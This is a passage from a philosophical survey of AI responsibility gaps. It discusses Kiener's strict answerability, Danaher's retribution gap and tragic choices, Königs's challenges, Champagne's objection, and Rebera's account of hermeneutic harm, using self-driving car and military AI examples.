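Kiener admits that there is no guarantee anyone will step forward. He adds that doing so can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could do it meaningfully, and that employers could make answerability a condition of certain jobs. He also admits that his proposal does not close a gap in blame. The lead engineer of the fully tested car could make herself answerable to the family, but she would be no more to blame than before. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could accept all of this except Kiener's initial assumption that there is a gap.

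### Strict moral answerability

Kiener himself gave up that assumption in *AI and Responsibility*, which appeared online in 2024 and in print in 2025. He argues there that people are often answerable already, without declaring anything. A person is answerable if they caused the harm, wholly or in part (the causation clause), and had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that kind (the obligation clause). Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability" because it does not require fault.

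The unlucky lorry driver meets both clauses. Bernard Williams invented him to illustrate "agent-regret", the special sorrow of having caused a harm oneself. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, since the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Kiener replies with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not vanish when you fail to act on it. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver took every precaution, but his precautions failed, so Kiener asks what the next best thing for him to do is. Kiener thinks it would be callous to shrug and call it bad luck, and that the driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed, and even if they already know that he was careful. He offers this as the best explanation of the case, not as a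 proof.

With AI, many people contribute to a harm. Kiener works through the possibilities with Carol, who develops a self-driving car's software, and Dan, who uses the car:

- An anomaly in Carol's system and Dan's settings would each have been enough to cause the crash. Both are fully answerable, because responsibility does not shrink when others share it.
- Dan's settings cause the crash, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have caused it otherwise. Only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system did not cause anything.
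- Carol's software speeds up during a brief gap in the fog, and Dan's fuel-saving tyres grip badly on the wet road. Neither alone would have caused the crash. Both are answerable, though one of them may have a stronger obligation to answer.

Most real cases resemble the fog case. In the case of the fully tested car, the engineers, the testers and the regulator's staff all contributed and had a duty to guard against the car hitting pedestrians. Each of them owes the family an answer, though none is to blame. Kiener sees an "abundance" of responsibility here, whereas Matthias saw too little.

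Kiener's argument is weakest where it moves from one driver to a whole industry. It seems callous for the lorry driver to say that the death has nothing to do with him, but less clearly so for someone who designed the car's warning icons. Kiener holds that even a minute contribution is enough, but the intuition supporting this view weakens as the contributions get smaller.

An abundance of responsibility creates its own dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener may be overstating the difficulty. He says himself that people with a greater degree of responsibility may be the right ones to approach first, which gives the family a fair place to start. Being asked for an explanation is also a much lighter burden than being punished.

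He also gives declarations a new use here. Critics had objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can now reply that the responsibility already existed, and that a volunteer only allows others to hold her answerable without treating her unfairly. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, makes strict answerability the central idea and sets taking responsibility beside it. A chapter on abundance comes just before one called "Closing AI's Responsibility Gap at Will". The book also draws on law, including the rules under which a state can waive its immunity. This is a good parallel for the volunteer, because a state that waives its immunity lets a court proceed against it but does not create the wrong by doing so.

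### Whether a gap in blame remains

An opponent can accept the claims about answerability but object that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but that is not a gap, because nobody needs to be. He argues that once society has a workable and fair system for holding people answerable, it is unclear what further need blame would serve. Blame may still follow if an inquiry finds someone at fault, so those who believe in gaps have to show why blame is needed when an inquiry finds no fault.

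This is a fair demand, but Kiener's answer depends on a workable and fair system, and his own dilemma is that such a system is hard to set up. Until one exists, he cannot say that it has removed the need for blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can answer more simply, without relying on a new institution, that blame was never fitting if everyone has an excuse.

Kiener's 2022 paper lists Himmelreich and Tigard among those who deny that gaps exist, while Tigard does not cite Himmelreich. Kiener does not mention Hindriks and Veluwenkamp in the notes to his later paper, and they have not replied to him. As a result, nobody has argued out the case of the low-risk car, on which Kiener differs most from them. He can agree with them that the pedestrian's death was a blameless accident and still hold that the car's makers owe the family an answer.

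## Danaher and Königs on whether a gap would do harm

Kiener asked what need blame would still serve once people have a fair way of getting answers. John Danaher had already suggested one in 2016. People who suffer a harm often want someone punished for it, and Danaher thinks this wish can do damage when nobody deserves the punishment. Peter Königs, by contrast, doubts that responsibility gaps occur and thinks they would do little harm if they did.

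### Danaher's retribution gap

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, sets the question of compensation aside, because strict liability or a public insurance fund could pay the victims of robots. Punishment is harder to arrange. According to retributivism, wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, so there has to be a culpable person to punish. Danaher's argument has six steps:

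1. When an agent causes a harm, people look to blame and punish that agent, or someone responsible for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. So people will look to punish robots, or the people who make them.
4. But neither the robots nor their makers will be appropriate targets.
5. If people want an appropriate target and there is none, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create retribution gaps.

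The first premise is partly a claim about psychology. Danaher points out that people tend to see agents behind events, that every human society punishes, and that people in experiments punish those who break a group's norms even at a cost to themselves. He also relies on the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people fit the punishment to how wrong the act was and how blameworthy the offender.

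In support of the fourth premise, Danaher doubts that robots have real intentions or respond to moral reasons. He also doubts that punishing them would satisfy anyone, since after the 2008 financial crisis people wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just fines for the banks. A learning machine may also do things its makers neither intended nor recklessly risked. They may still bear some blame, but it will be weak and spread over a large team, too little to match the gravity of a death. Danaher claims only that blaming makers becomes harder as robots become more independent, not that it is always wrong.

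Danaher thinks retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary negligence is not enough. If the engineers of the under-tested car skipped the night tests through a simple oversight, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would blame them for the death, but Danaher would not think they deserved retribution. So there can be a retribution gap even where someone is to blame.

Danaher raises an obvious objection to his own fifth premise. If nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping punishment they deserve, so a retributivist has nothing to regret. He accepts this, but the gap he has in mind is between what people want and what anyone deserves, and the wish to punish can have consequences even if it is mistaken. So the claim that blame is not fitting does not refute him, and he already says much the same in his fourth premise.

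Danaher expects three consequences. People may scapegoat programmers, or companies may shift the blame onto their robots. People may lose trust in a legal system that punishes nobody, and some may turn to vigilantism. Opponents of retribution may also find people more willing to consider other approaches to crime, which he presents as an opportunity for them.

People might still try to fill the gap by punishing the robot, much as the hotel owner Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*. Danaher replies that people who took out their anger on robots would be deceiving themselves, and that a company could exploit this to escape blame it deserved.

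Another proposal is to make a company's senior managers responsible for its robots, as military commanders are for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work, but he recalls Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita allegedly did not know of the crimes. A rule that strict could lead to people being punished who do not deserve it.

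de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, applies this to cars. A passenger chooses the destination, a company's software chooses the route, and other firms may have written parts of that software, so there may be no single commander. De Jong doubts that blaming everyone a little would add up to the right total. That assumes a death calls for a fixed amount of blame, however much fault there was. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would reject the assumption, but angry relatives may well share it.

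### What Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could reply

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could consistently accept Danaher's conclusion, because a retribution gap in his sense is not a responsibility gap in theirs. They would do better to question how long the wish to punish lasts. Someone who learned to check for excuses and for earlier mistakes by the enablers might stop wanting to punish a careful engineer and could direct their anger at a careless one.

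Carlsmith and Darley's findings support this reply. If people fit punishment to blameworthiness, learning that nobody was at fault should weaken their wish to punish. Danaher's argument requires that wish to persist even then, and evidence that people are retributivists does not show that it would. He considers the suggestion that people should adjust their judgements, but answers that society would still have to deal with the threat to the law.

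Kraaijeveld argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) that retributive intuitions cannot justify retribution when there is nobody to blame. Danaher can agree, since he never claimed that these intuitions justify punishing the innocent. But they disagree about the main problem, which Kraaijeveld thinks is how people act on the intuitions. Kraaijeveld compares them to implicit biases, which people should take responsibility for controlling even if they did not choose them.

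Closing control gaps would reduce the number of deaths, and so the number of people looking for someone to blame, but it would not solve Danaher's problem. If low-risk cars drove a trillion kilometres a year, they would still have about 1,000 fatal crashes. Each could leave a family wanting someone punished, even if nobody was to blame.

The fully tested car would have 6,000 fatal crashes over the same distance. Once the crash records showed how dangerous it was, its engineers would make very tempting scapegoats, however careful they had been.

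### An experiment on whom people hold responsible

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested people's reactions to a story based on Sparrow's bombing example. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Depending on the version participants read, the pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general each were.

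Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers. The final sample had 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whether a human or an AI flew the plane, but they held the AI pilot less morally responsible. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The AI's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from the midpoint in Japan.

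They also held the general 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations more responsible when he had sent the AI. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human team and the team with the AI.

So people held both the machine and the human responsible, rather than nobody. Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher's hypothesis about the desire for retributive blame seems valid. This goes too far, because they asked about responsibility, not punishment. A participant could call EMEX2 responsible without wanting anyone to suffer for it. Kneer and Christen do cite work on punishment by Feier and colleagues, which found that superiors escape punishment more easily if they delegate a task to a machine rather than a person.

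Kneer and Christen also remark that people partly excuse the humans higher up when an AI is involved, but their own figures for the general suggest the opposite. They did find that people held the general who sent the AI less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb.

The experiment bears on Danaher's first premise, since it shows that people assign responsibility even when a machine did the harm. It cannot show that they are wrong to do so, because the story does not establish that the general took every precaution. Participants may have thought him careless, in which case Hindriks and Veluwenkamp might blame him too. The researchers also did not ask about programmers or manufacturers, and reactions to a deliberate war crime are a poor guide to reactions to a road accident. To test whether a retribution gap lasts, researchers would have to tell people that everyone had taken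 due care and ask whether they still wanted someone punished.

People's willingness to blame EMEX2 even creates a difficulty for Danaher. If they are content to blame the machine, they may not feel the frustration that he fears would threaten the law. His worry about companies that hide behind their robots then becomes the more pressing one.

### Danaher on gaps that people should welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good. A tragic choice is one between moral obligations that nobody can reconcile, so whatever a person does leaves a moral stain. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients faces such a choice. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by leaving it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Leaving it to another person only moves the burden.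 Danaher thinks leaving it to a machine can reduce the burden, but only if people accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the result.

Danaher claims this only for some choices, and warns that some machines make the burden heavier. It is also unclear how much of the choice a machine takes over. If a hospital's engineers program a rule that favours younger patients, they have made the tragic choice themselves, for many patients at once. Even if the doctor is relieved of the burden, the dead patient's family may still want someone punished. The argument does not help with the three crashes, since no one had to choose between two lives in any of them.

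It does suggest a reply to Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's incoherence argument. Some philosophers deny that the doctor faces a real dilemma, because "ought implies can" and she cannot save both patients. Danaher, following Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, finds this unconvincing, because the conflict still feels real to the person who has to choose. Anyone who thinks an obligation can outlast the ability to fulfil it has little reason to accept "reason implies can", on which the incoherence argument depends.

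### Königs's two challenges

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs says that a gap exists when a system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible for what it did. The public may also demand a culprit, but his definition doesn't require this.

Königs first challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say when they arise. Suppose an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce its risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not predict what it would do. The same is true if she acted recklessly or maliciously. Gaps can therefore occur only where people took due care. Believers in gaps have to explain what a careful person could do that would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one.

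The engineers of the fully tested car have an excuse, but so would the engineers of an ordinary car with an undetectable flaw in its brakes. Even on Königs's definition, the crash is a gap only if the danger stayed hidden because the car had taught itself to drive.

The second challenge is to say why gaps would be bad. Many writers fear that without the threat of blame, damages or punishment, makers would stop taking care. Königs answers that the threat remains where it is needed, because a careless maker is still responsible. He adds that it might be fair to make people pay damages, or to punish them as a deterrent, even if they were not to blame.

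This answers the worry in principle, but Königs admits that it is hard to say in practice how much care a new and unpredictable technology requires. If courts cannot tell careless makers from careful ones, some careless makers will escape blame, and others will expect to escape it. The threat of blame also gives the makers of the fully tested car no reason to invent a better test than the standard requires. A duty to pay for every death would give them a reason, and Königs leaves room for such a duty.

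He also replies to Sparrow, who held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. The usual rules of war require armies to attack only military targets, to keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means available. An army can obey or break any of these rules whether or not anyone is responsible.

Königs answers Sparrow's point about respect for the enemy by saying that saving even one life matters more than sending a message, and that an army could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments or holding a minute's silence. These are weak substitutes, because they do not require anyone to justify a death. An officer who is answerable in Kiener's sense would come much closer to what Sparrow wanted, even if she was not to blame.

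Königs argues against Danaher that society should not cater to retributive desires, and that it is odd to wish for more blameworthy people just so that others can blame them. He also hopes that punishing careless makers will satisfy the public. But Danaher is worried about what frustrated people might do, which is a problem even if their desire is not worth satisfying. Punishing careless makers also does not help with the low-risk car or the fully tested car, because neither had a careless maker.

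Hindriks and Veluwenkamp have much in common with Königs, whose careless engineer is to blame in the same way as their negligent enablers. They disagree about what problem remains when no one has been careless. Königs sees little cause for concern about responsibility in either the low-risk car or the fully tested one. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp agree about the low-risk car, but they think the fully tested car has a control gap that someone has to close. Königs does not deny this, but his two challenges do not reveal the gap.

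### Champagne's objection

Marc Champagne thinks that Königs contradicts himself. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), he argues that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. Nobody can say that a calamity has happened but that nothing about it is bad. Champagne reasons that if the ability to assign responsibility is good, then the inability to assign it is bad.

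That does not follow. It is good that doctors can treat malaria, but it is no loss that they cannot treat it in someone who does not have it. Likewise, it may be no loss that people cannot assign blame where nobody deserves any. Königs had also foreseen the objection, and wrote that if gaps were problems by definition, he would simply say that there are none. Champagne would count this reply as progress, and it would bring Königs close to Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, whose definition requires that blame be fitting.

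Champagne's more substantial complaint is about autonomy. He argues that if a robot really makes its own decisions, its makers cannot foresee or limit them, so it makes no sense to call the makers negligent. He compares such a robot to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which fires cartoon bullets that choose their own direction.

But makers can influence how often a machine does harm without controlling any single act. Champagne accepts that a learning lift will tend to keep waiting times short. The engineers of the under-tested car could have tested it at night, even though they did not choose which pedestrian it would hit. Whoever handed out the cartoon revolver would also bear some responsibility. Champagne himself says that people can refuse to release such machines, or demand beforehand that someone be answerable for them.

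### Victims who cannot make sense of the harm

Andrew Rebera (2024) starts from the victims instead. In *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, he discusses feelings such as resentment, with which people respond to how others treat them. You may resent a driver who hits you, then stop resenting her when you learn that she had a seizure. Rebera argues that adjusting such feelings is part of how victims make sense of what happened, and that machines can disrupt this process. The victim may then suffer a second harm, which he calls hermeneutic harm. He argues that this can happen whether or not responsibility gaps are real.

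In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) define hermeneutic harm as pain caused by a prolonged inability to make sense of an event. They quote Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in apartheid South Africa: "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive". An explanation often helps, but it may not be enough. In one of their examples, a bank sends a rejected loan applicant a huge data file about its AI's decision, which she can't make sense of.

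Königs did not consider this harm, though it does not quite meet his second challenge, since it does not depend on a gap. It also differs from Danaher's worry, because the victims suffer it themselves and punishing someone might not cure it. Rebera and colleagues argue that machines can cause it even when they work as intended, so closing control gaps would not prevent it.

They allow that people can sometimes come to terms with a harm by calling it bad luck. The family of the pedestrian killed by the low-risk car might do so if they learned that the engineers had been careful and the car was safer than it had to be. But when an agent causes a harm, people usually look for its motives, and a car that decides for itself can seem like an agent even though it has no motive for them to resent or forgive.
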